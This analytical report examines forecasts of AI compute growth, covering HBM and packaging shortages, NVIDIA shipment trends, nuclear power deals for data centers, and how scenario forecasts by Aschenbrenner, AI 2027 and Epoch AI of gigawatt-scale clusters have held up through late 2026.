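The four American designers' spending on chip components also rose, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. Memory grew from 52% of their component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each chip also carried more memory, so these figures do not measure its price. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the previous generation's H200.

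Chip designers could have got more computing power out of the limited supply of memory by putting less on each chip. A B300 does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100 and has 114 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent, compared with 80 on the H100 itself. At the H100's ratio, the same memory would have supported about 40% more computing power, if TSMC could have made and packaged the extra processors. The designers chose more memory per chip because serving a model depends so heavily on it. Despite the shortage, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year in early 2026, faster than their computing power.

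A designer that had secured its memory could still expand quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips and supplies them, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

The claim that memory would keep AI companies from getting all the chips they wanted has held up to late 2026, but it is too early to judge it for 2027. A claim that the shortage would stop AI computing from growing would already have failed.

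### Why growth slowed after 2023

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The slowdown coincides with the two shortages, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

This can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates of NVIDIA's shipments. Growth in computing power equals growth in the number of processor dies multiplied by growth in computing power per die. An H100 has one large die, while the Blackwell chips that NVIDIA began shipping in late 2024 (the B200 and B300) have two, so each Blackwell chip counts as two dies in the table.

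| NVIDIA's quarterly shipments | Growth, late 2022 to late 2023 | Growth per year, late 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 5.8× | 2.6× |
| Processor dies | 2.7× | 2.2× |
| Computing power per die | 2.2× | 1.15× |

The number of dies grew only a little more slowly after 2023, but the performance gain from each new generation of die shrank much more. During 2023 NVIDIA's customers switched from the A100 to the H100, which does about three times as much 8-bit arithmetic, the measure used in these estimates. A Blackwell die does only about a quarter more than an H100.

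If the number of dies had kept growing 2.7-fold a year after 2023, computing power would have grown about 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. If improvement per die had continued at the 2023 pace, computing power would have grown almost fivefold a year. So most of the slowdown would have happened even if factories had kept up their 2023 pace. Growth in 2023 also started from a low base, because NVIDIA shipped about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022, down from 226,000 two quarters earlier.

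This calculation covers only NVIDIA and stops before the memory shortage was at its worst. Later data do not show a clear effect of the shortage either. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth slowed further by mid-2026, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Supply limits still mattered, but they were present throughout. TSMC was already leaving a fifth of packaging demand unmet in 2023, when computing power grew sixfold. The shortages explain why buyers have received fewer chips than they wanted every year since 2023, but they are a much weaker explanation for the slower growth in later years.

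Limited money is becoming another cause of slower growth. NVIDIA's data center revenue rose from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion and then $115.3 billion over three fiscal years, according to Epoch AI, and its customers cannot keep tripling their spending for long. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter five of the largest customers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, would be investing more than their operations brought in. Total investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so making chip output grow faster would take "dramatic economic changes", according to another Epoch AI analysis. A return to sixfold growth would be very unlikely even without a memory shortage.

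### The May 2026 compute crunch essay

In an essay, Epoch AI asked whether demand for AI would outgrow the supply of chips. It supposed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6.

The number of tokens the chips could generate depends heavily on how much text the model must process before it replies. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000, which is common when an AI agent works on a large body of code, only 500 million. To estimate demand, Epoch AI considered a scenario in which every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as employees of Meta or Apple do. Those engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

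Supply therefore looked ample for short requests and possibly inadequate for the longest ones. But the number of tokens AI companies processed was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near.

The tenfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts tokens companies served, so some combination of spare capacity, better software and smaller models must have covered the difference between tenfold and 3.4-fold growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that the totals mix large and small models and that efficiency gains probably made much of the growth possible. If those gains continue, token use can keep growing faster than the stock of chips. Hardware has also improved more for this kind of work than the essay assumed.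 In November Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

The essay predicts that tokens from the largest models will become more expensive and that ordinary users will move to smaller models, which are improving quickly enough to match today's best models soon. Anthropic had already cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. The essay gives no date, and it does not predict that AI use will stop growing.

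### Why factories were harder to replace than generators

The packaging shortage eased faster than the turbine shortage. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, while GE Vernova's much smaller expansion will take until 2030. Packaging was easier to expand because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits in a processor, so making interposers does not require the most advanced lithography machines.

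The bigger difference is that packaging and memory had no substitutes. A computer can run on electricity from a large turbine, a ship engine or a fuel cell, so a buyer who could not get one machine ordered another. Engineers design an AI processor for a particular kind of HBM at a particular distance on an interposer. They would have to redesign it to use phone memory, and it would then run large models far more slowly. An AI chip designer had only three suppliers of HBM and, for most purposes, one supplier of packaging.

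With so few suppliers, a handful of cautious managers also decided how fast supply grew. On the July 2023 call, Wei expected TSMC's revenue to fall by about 10% that year, and the company planned to spend near the low end of its investment budget. AI processors brought in only about 6% of revenue. Liu warned that nobody could project the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term. Turbine makers were cautious too, but their customers had other suppliers.

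### When a shortage counts as a limit

A shortage limits AI less when AI chip designers can outbid other buyers. The four big American designers used only about 11% of the world's capacity for advanced processor dies in 2024 and 2025. When they needed more, they could outbid the makers of phones and personal computers, so Epoch AI calls this a softer constraint. AI companies faced higher prices but had the revenue to pay them. There were far fewer outside buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM, because almost all the output already went into AI chips. Once Chinese buyers were gone, the American designers could mostly take supply only from one another, and total output grew only as fast as the factories did.

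A single AI company's computing can still grow faster than the world total. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These companies use less than half of the world's AI computing, so they have room to increase their share. But a company that started with a tenth of the total and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold, would have all of it in about five years. The shortages have therefore had little effect so far on forecasts about the leading companies' next models. They matter more for forecasts that run to 2030, although Epoch AI judged in 2024 that far larger training runs would probably still be feasible by then.

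Processor dies may be the next input to run short. NVIDIA's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which phone makers also want. AI companies can outbid those buyers for a while, but the number of wafers they can take from others is limited, so additional supply will eventually have to come from new factories.

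## New nuclear power for data centers

Reactors take even longer to build than memory factories, and money and political support have not changed that so far. In its March 2025 paper on electricity supply, CSIS wrote that nuclear power's "primary contribution will be post-2030". A large new reactor takes six years or more even if all goes well, so one begun in 2025 could not run before the early 2030s. Developers of the first small reactors hoped to finish around 2030, but CSIS expected no significant output from them until the mid-2030s. Before then, it expected only modest additions from reopening closed plants and upgrading operating ones.

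Technology companies signed nuclear contracts anyway. The table lists the main American deals from 2024 to 2026, along with Palisades, a restart with no technology company as a customer.

| Type | Plant | Buyer | Size | Promised date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | 1,920 MW | Full amount by 2032 | Reactors running |
| Running | Clinton, Illinois | Meta | 1,121 MW | June 2027 | Reactor running, contract not started |
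| Running | Three Vistra plants, Ohio and Pennsylvania | Meta | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW of upgrades | Upgrades by 2034 | Reactors running |
| Restart | Palisades, Michigan | No technology company | 805 MW | October 2025 | Fuel loaded, not generating |
| Restart | Crane (Three Mile Island Unit 1), Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 835 MW | 2028, now 2027 | License approvals pending in September |
| Restart | Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google | 615 MW | Early 2029 | Federal loan closed, approval pending |
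| New | Hermes 2, Tennessee | Google | 50 MW | 2030 | Not operating |
| New | Cascade, Washington State | Amazon | Up to 960 MW | 2030s | Not operating |
| New | Sullivan County, Indiana | Amazon | 960 MW | None given | Feasibility work |
| New | Two TerraPower reactors | Meta | 690 MW | 2032 at the earliest | Not operating |

None of the restarts or new reactors in the table was generating electricity at the start of December 2026. Data centers were therefore receiving no new nuclear power under these deals, except from any small upgrades at running plants. The largest purchases, more than 5 GW in all, are from reactors that were already supplying the grid.

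### Running plants and the Susquehanna ruling

A contract with a running plant is the quickest way for a company to buy nuclear power, because nobody has to build anything. Howland (2026), in *Existing power plants are ‘bedrock’ in supplying data centers*, reports that the chief executive of Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, calls existing plants the "bedrock" of data center supply. But such a contract adds no electricity to the system. If Meta buys the output of the Clinton plant, the plant's previous customers have to get their power elsewhere.

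In March 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant from Talen, the plant's majority owner, with a contract for up to 960 MW. The campus would take its power directly from the reactors instead of through the grid. An existing agreement allowed 300 MW of such direct supply, and PJM, the regional grid operator, asked federal regulators at FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW. Two utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected that Amazon would avoid transmission charges that other customers would then have to pay.

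On 1 November 2024 FERC rejected the agreement by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM had not shown why the agreement needed its unusual terms. CSIS calls these grounds narrow and technical but considers the underlying worry serious. Many nuclear plants in PJM's region sell power on the open market and could sign similar deals. CSIS argues that to everyone else this would look like a sudden wave of plant closures, with no one obliged to build replacements.

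The size of the plant supports the worry. PJM credits nuclear plants with 95% of their capacity, so 1,920 MW from Susquehanna counts as about 1,820 MW at the peak, or 28% of the shortfall in PJM's December 2025 auction. The comparison with a closure is weaker if Amazon would otherwise have built the same data center elsewhere in the region and connected it to the grid, because demand would have risen by the same amount. The dispute would then be mostly about who pays for the wires. As a compromise, CSIS proposed that the government could approve such deals until 2030 if the parties committed to building an equal amount of new generation.

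In June 2025 Talen and Amazon replaced their contract with one for 1,920 MW, twice the original amount, running until 2042. Because the power would travel over the grid, the companies no longer needed the permission FERC had refused. FERC had not ordered general rules for data centers beside power plants when it rejected the Susquehanna agreement, but in December 2025 it ordered PJM to write them.

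The verdict for purchases from running plants is "bypassed", because technology companies contracted for gigawatts of nuclear power without waiting for new reactors. It applies only to the companies' own supply, since these purchases added no electricity to the country's supply.

Some newer contracts do add capacity. Constellation now offers to pair its reactors with new batteries, other generators and customers who cut their use on request (Martucci 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). Uprates, which are upgrades that let existing reactors produce more power, could add upwards of 3 GW nationally, according to an industry estimate cited by CSIS. One $800 million project at two Illinois plants will add 135 MW for about $5,900 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of a large gas plant.

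### Three closed plants

The three restarts have had strong political support. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for them, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). The Biden administration approved the first loan, for Palisades, and the Trump administration kept paying it out. Together the plants would return 2.25 GW to the grid.

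Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building a new plant because the reactor, cooling system and power lines already exist. The owner has to inspect and repair the equipment, rehire and train operators, buy fuel and persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to restore permission to operate. Reactors have restarted after long outages, but the Associated Press knows of no commercial reactor that has generated electricity again after decommissioning began.

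Palisades is the furthest along, but it is also the most delayed. It closed in May 2022, and in early 2025 the plan was to reopen it as soon as that October. Its owner, Holtec, didn't begin loading fuel until the end of August 2026. Within weeks, one fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) tilted after the loading machine released it, and ordinary equipment could not lift it out safely. Holtec had a special machine designed and built in two weeks, and the NRC issued an emergency change to the plant's license so that workers could use it, according to World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026).

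At the end of October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he hoped Palisades would restart by the end of November and predicted that it would by the end of the year (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). On 30 November all 204 fuel assemblies were in place, but the reactor was still cold, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Operators still had to finish tests, heat the cooling system to its working temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in steps. Palisades is therefore at least 13 months behind the earliest date for its return.

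Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, is the only restart that appears to be running early. When Microsoft signed its contract in September 2024, Constellation planned to reopen the plant in 2028. Two years later the company told World Nuclear News that the work "remains ahead of schedule" for 2027 (*NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). This is the owner's judgment, but federal regulators also said in July that the plant was on track to produce power by mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026).

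FERC also let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from another plant in Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. That covers most of the reactor's 835 MW. In September Constellation was still waiting for the NRC to decide on an exemption and three license amendments. Palisades had cleared its licensing obstacles before the fuel assembly tilted, so Crane could still lose its lead before it starts generating.

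Duane Arnold is scheduled to reopen last. Its owner, NextEra, plans to restart it by early 2029 and has a 25-year contract with Google and a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Google will take most of the power (Stan, *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google*, 2026).

Critics doubt that speed should be the priority. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that engineers designed these plants for the natural disasters of an earlier era, and that the owners are not spending what is needed to make them safe enough. Duane Arnold's history partly supports him, since a windstorm damaged the plant in August 2020 and ended its operation two months early. If regulators agreed with Lyman, the owners would have to pay for more work, and the dates would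 probably slip.

It is too early for a verdict on restarts. CSIS expected the three restarts but pointed out that no more can follow, because every other retired American reactor is too far into decommissioning to come back. That limit looks firm. Even if all three plants reopen, their combined capacity will equal about a quarter of the data center capacity that North America added in 2025. If Crane reopens in 2027, it will disprove the stronger claim, which CSIS did not make, that no additional nuclear power could reach AI companies before 2030.

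### Vogtle, NuScale and the new designs

The main evidence against new large reactors comes from the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, each about seven years late. They cost $32 billion, including $18 billion in overruns, according to CSIS. Together they have about 2.2 GW of capacity, so they cost more than $14,000 per kilowatt, nearly six times the price per kilowatt of a large gas plant. The chief executive of Entergy, which runs several reactors, said a new plant could cost more than his company's entire balance sheet.

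Supporters reply that Vogtle was the first American project of its design and that the next one can avoid its mistakes. Stephen Kuczynski, who oversaw its completion, called the risk of building more "exaggerated". He may be right about the cost, but CSIS's six-year estimate already assumes that construction goes well, so even a well-run project would open after 2030.

Small modular reactors are meant to solve this by moving much of the work into factories and repeating one design. In the best-known attempt, the American company NuScale planned six reactors totaling 462 MW in Idaho for a group of small utilities based in Utah. The expected price of the power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour in January 2023, and the project ended that November because the group could not sign up enough buyers.

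NuScale's cancellation is weaker evidence about AI than Vogtle is. NuScale's customers were towns that could buy cheaper power elsewhere, whereas technology companies pay extra for steady, carbon-free electricity. The cancellation shows that a reactor developer can fail even after regulators approve its design, but a richer customer might have kept the project going.

Amazon is now testing that possibility in Indiana. In October 2026 the reactor company X-energy and American Electric Power agreed to study a plant of twelve 80 MW reactors at a former coal plant. X-energy (2026) describes it as the second project in a plan with Amazon for at least 5 GW of such reactors. World Nuclear News' *AEP, Amazon and X-energy planning 12-SMR plant* (2026) reports that Amazon will pay for development and intends to sign a long contract that covers the cost of the plant and its operation. That would remove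 much of the financial risk that the Entergy executive described.

The 12 small nuclear reactors that Amazon is funding in Indiana will not be built quickly. The project's partners have given no construction date or cost (Niño, *Amazon will fund the development of 12 small nuclear reactors*, 2026). They expect to decide whether to build by 2029 (Radar Digital, *Amazon finances 960 MW nuclear project in Indiana*, 2026). If they decided to build that year and construction took only four years, the first power would arrive in 2033.

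Fuel is another obstacle. X-energy, TerraPower and several other developers need uranium enriched well above the 5% that ordinary reactors use, and for years the only commercial supplier was Russian. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower delayed its first plant, in Wyoming, from 2028 to 2030 for lack of fuel. American production has since begun but is still small.

The United States may still be able to build reactors quickly. CSIS notes that the country completed 43 of them, with 52 GW of capacity, between 1982 and 1991, and that China has built 27 in the past decade. But American utilities had ordered nearly all of those 43 by the mid-1970s. The precedent suggests that a large nuclear program is possible in the late 2030s if companies place enough orders now, but it is little evidence that new reactors could supply much power by 2030.

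The restarts are only partial evidence that regulators could approve new reactors faster. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, treats them as a lesson in regulatory speed. But at Crane, the NRC is reviewing a reactor that it oversaw for decades and whose old license would have lasted until 2034. The NRC has much more to check in a new design, and faster approval does not shorten construction.

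The verdict for new reactors so far is "held". It is provisional until 2030, but little could overturn it now. In CSIS's best case, a large reactor begun in December 2026 would open at the end of 2032. Of the new reactors in the table, only Hermes 2 is promised as early as 2030, and its 50 MW would power about 25,000 H100s.

### What slow reactors limit

Even if all three restarts succeed and AI companies get every megawatt, the reactors will supply only 3% to 8% of the power that Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need by 2030. Leaving new reactors out of a forecast would change its total very little, because builders were already relying on the grid and gas.

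An objection about one source of power can therefore be right even if that source doesn't limit the total supply. Slow reactors would hold back AI computing only if builders had no other way to get the power, or if a forecast assumed that nuclear plants would supply a large share of it. Nobody building for 2027 is in that position. Delays are a bigger problem for companies that have promised to run on carbon-free electricity. They can replace a late reactor with gas engines and open the data center on time, but they will miss their climate targets.

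## Scenario forecasts of gigawatt clusters

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that a single AI cluster would need a fifth of America's electricity by about 2030, and proposed powering it with natural gas. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he concedes that to most people this "seems completely out of the question". The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, met similar objections. Both forecasts give quantities and dates, and the earliest dates have now passed.

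### Ten times the power every two years

Aschenbrenner started with the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022. By outside estimates, it had about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. The largest training runs had been growing tenfold every two years, and he extended that trend to 2030.

| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
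| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| About 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| About 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| About 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| About 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The power column is based on 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling. Aschenbrenner knew of SemiAnalysis's 1.4-kilowatt figure for the H100 but expected some efficiency gains. He thought that if chips improved much more than that, companies would use the same power to do more computing. Running 100 GW for a year takes 876 terawatt-hours, while the United States generates about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year.

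He agreed with his critics that power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, but argued that natural gas could provide enough of it. The shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day, which could fuel almost 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of plants that also use their exhaust heat. He calculated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year.

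His estimate of 1,200 wells is too low by his own figures. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day each, they would supply between 50 and 83 GW, depending on the type of plant. The full 100 GW would take 1,440 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling, which is still fast enough for a 2030 forecast.

His estimate for the power plants was further off. He assumed that an efficient gas plant would cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt and take about two years to build. At the late-2025 price of about $2,500 per kilowatt, 100 GW of plants would cost $250 billion instead of $100 billion. Because of the wait for turbines, most plants ordered in 2025 would open after 2030.

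Aschenbrenner expected chips to be less of a problem than power, though he correctly named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the near-term bottlenecks. He said both were comparatively easy to expand, but memory proved harder to expand than packaging.

The LessWrong post *New Bloomberg article on data center buildouts pitched to the US government* calculates that if a 150 MW cluster costs $4 billion, $1 trillion buys about 37 GW, not the forecast 100 GW. The post still considers 100 GW a reasonable total, since several companies will build clusters and will also need data centers to serve their models.

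### 100 million chips by the end of 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projected the world's total AI computing capacity. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, so capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year. To estimate production growth, he looked at packaging and memory, which he judged would limit output. He expected both to double each year, then lowered that rate because newer chips are harder to make.

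| End of year | H100-equivalents worldwide | Power for AI worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | 62 GW |

The scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, would use 15% to 20% of the chips and about 10 GW of power by December 2027. Dean's power figure is a company total, so it does not require a single 10 GW site.

Dave Friedman objected in his newsletter that OpenBrain would be running 100 million H100-equivalents, which would draw 70 GW at full load, or 700 watts each, the rating of a bare H100. A reader pointed out that Friedman had confused the world's chips with one company's. The scenario had about 80 million chips worldwide at that point, of which OpenBrain used 18%. At 700 watts each, those 14.4 million chips draw 10 GW, which is Dean's own figure. Another reader had asked the scenario's authors whether their costs covered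 cooling and infrastructure, and reported that they did, which matches Dean's notes. Once corrected, the objection no longer rules out any part of the forecast, so it cannot be scored.

A better criticism would have been that Dean's power figures were too low. He allowed 1,000 watts per H100 at the data center, while an efficient site needs about 1,750. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 12% more than Dean forecast, and that AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity, twice his figure. AI companies therefore needed far more power in the scenario's first year than it assumed, and they appear to have obtained most of it.

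The chip forecast has also been slightly low so far. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the stock will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later, unless the memory shortage slows growth.

The 10 GW figure for the leading company now looks ordinary. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Either company could reach 10 GW a year later by at most doubling its capacity, a slower rate of growth than OpenAI's between 2023 and 2025.

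Dean's national figure of 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027 is harder to check. In its overview of AI data centers, Epoch AI expects only 20 to 30 GW there by late 2027. However, American owners held about three-quarters of the computing power in a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, according to a summary quoted by Human Progress. If the same share applies to the worldwide total of 30 GW at the end of 2025, the United States had about 22 GW by then. But Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimated American AI capacity at only about 5 GW when their joint report appeared, according to Modern Power Systems. These estimates are too far apart to show whether Dean's 50 GW is too high.

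### Epoch AI's 2024 audit

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, is the most detailed early assessment of forecasts like these. It examines whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). After six more years at that rate, they would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

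To estimate the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. That cluster needed 27 MW, or 1,700 watts per chip counting the whole site. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed fourfold, less precise arithmetic twofold and longer training threefold, or 24-fold in all. Power would then have to grow about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

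Epoch AI then estimated the supply of four inputs in 2030, the share one developer could get, and the largest training run each input would allow. It used ranges instead of single values for the uncertain quantities and combined them in a simulation.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
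| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | not a supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through a model's layers and between chips. A model trains on one batch of data after another, and latency sets a minimum time for each batch, however many chips a company buys. There could therefore be too little time to train a very large model on enough data.

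The power range for a single site ran from about 960 MW, the size of Amazon's original contract at the Susquehanna nuclear plant, to the 5 GW upper limit of a campus that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning. Epoch AI thought a training run that relied on local power was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, because it expected all the data centers in Northern Virginia together to have about that much power by 2030.

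The estimate for training across several sites began with about 40 GW of American data center capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If one company held a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. The range of 2 to 45 GW reflects the uncertainty in each step.

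Distant sites can share a training run because they need to exchange results only once per batch. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical fiber loop of 11,000 kilometers connecting data centers across the country. Each exchange would take about 110 milliseconds, which allows some 240 million exchanges in 300 days. The connections would also have to carry a lot of data, but laying more fiber is cheap compared with the chips. This matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast too, since he noted that power would be much easier to find if companies could spread it over 100 locations.

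Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips. It added that power might be easier to expand than chip supply, because the energy industry is less concentrated and the United States has added 100 GW before. Later shortages of turbines and memory fit that judgment.

It is too early to score the ranking of the limits or the 2 × 10^29 result, since both concern 2030, but the power supply estimate already looks too low. If the United States had 22 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, another rise of about a third would take it past the 30 GW that Epoch AI had expected in 2030. Epoch AI had deliberately made a conservative assumption that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, which in effect left out most of the generators that developers later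 ordered for themselves.

### The record for a single site

The largest AI site in August 2024 was a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic reached 398 MW in June 2025, and Colossus 2 reached about 946 MW in mid-2026. Campos and Cottier found in a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI that the power of the largest site had doubled every ten months. In November, New Carlisle was the largest, with 1,037 MW.

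The forecast of 1 GW around 2026 therefore came true, as did the forecast of a million H100-equivalents in one cluster. By Epoch AI's count of computing capacity, Colossus 2 needed about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to match the projection, and the chips installed by mid-June were enough. Aschenbrenner wrote that power was already the binding constraint at this scale, but he did not say that anyone had ruled out a gigawatt by 2026. If anyone did rule it out because of the wait for a grid connection, the verdict on that objection at Colossus 2 would be "bypassed".

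To extend the trend, take the 1,037 MW of early November 2026 and let it double every ten months. The end of 2028 is 26 months later, which gives

1,037 MW × 2^(26/10) ≈ 6.3 GW.

That is the basis for expecting about 6 GW, well below Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is estimated from only a few record sites over about two years.

| Doubling time | IT power at the end of 2028 | IT power at the end of 2030 |
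|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 9.9 GW | 79 GW |
| 10 months | 6.3 GW | 33 GW |
| 12 months | 4.7 GW | 19 GW |

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028 includes cooling, which makes the gap smaller. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 6.3 GW of IT power corresponds to 7.5 to 8.8 GW for the whole site. On the ten-month trend, the largest site would pass 10 GW of facility power in the spring of 2029, only a few months late. It would still be far below 100 GW at the end of 2030.

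Known construction projects suggest a lower figure. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, compared with about 3,700 MW on the trend. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in 15 months, so a company could still begin a larger site in 2027 and open much of it by the end of 2028.

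On 27 November, Musk gave the name Colossus 3 to SpaceX's proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, for which the company has requested up to 6 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote on the project.

Colossus 2 may also have retaken the record. On 6 December the Chinese news site TMTPost put it at 1,246 MW, without giving a source, in *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. Starting the trend from that figure would raise the estimate for the end of 2028 to about 7 GW. The article reports Musk's claim that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days. That would bring it to about 2.5 GW, far above the 1,531 MW that Epoch AI projects for 2027. A week earlier Musk had said that a new connection to TVA would add almost 1 GW, but according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX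 Colossus 2* (2026), TVA has confirmed neither an amount nor a date. Musk's last gigawatt announcement came months early, so it is safer to wait for satellite images.

Computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, faster than power has grown, because newer chips do more computing per watt. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. It expects the completed site to have 1,632 MW of IT power, or about 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the 10 million H100-equivalents in Aschenbrenner's table would need only about 4.4 GW of IT power. His computing forecast for 2028 could therefore come true even if his power forecast fails.

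### From 1 GW to 100 GW

Other forecasts for 2030 are far below 100 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year, a pace that would bring the largest to about 9 GW in 2030. According to Epoch AI, the later study with EPRI projects that the largest training runs that year will draw 4 to 16 GW. The power needs of the largest system have since grown faster than one doubling a year, but they would have to double every seven and a half months from now on to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030.

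Success at 1 GW is little evidence that a 100 GW cluster is possible, because a builder at the smaller scale can use what suppliers already have. xAI found a vacant warehouse and rented most of its turbines from one company. A 100 GW cluster would need more than five years of GE Vernova's turbine output at the rate planned for 2026. It would also need more capacity than the 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power that SemiAnalysis counts across all manufacturers. If the cluster were on one site and ran on gas, it would need about 41 pipelines the size of the one planned for Project Jupiter.

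The chips would be just as hard to find. The cluster would hold 100 million H100-equivalents, about five times as many as companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. More efficient chips would reduce the number of units, but using the full 100 GW would then require even more computing power. The cost may also be far above Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion. OpenAI's partners announced $500 billion for Stargate, whose planned capacity in April 2026 was a little over 9 GW. At that rate, 100 GW would cost more than $5 trillion, several times what the world now invests in AI each year.

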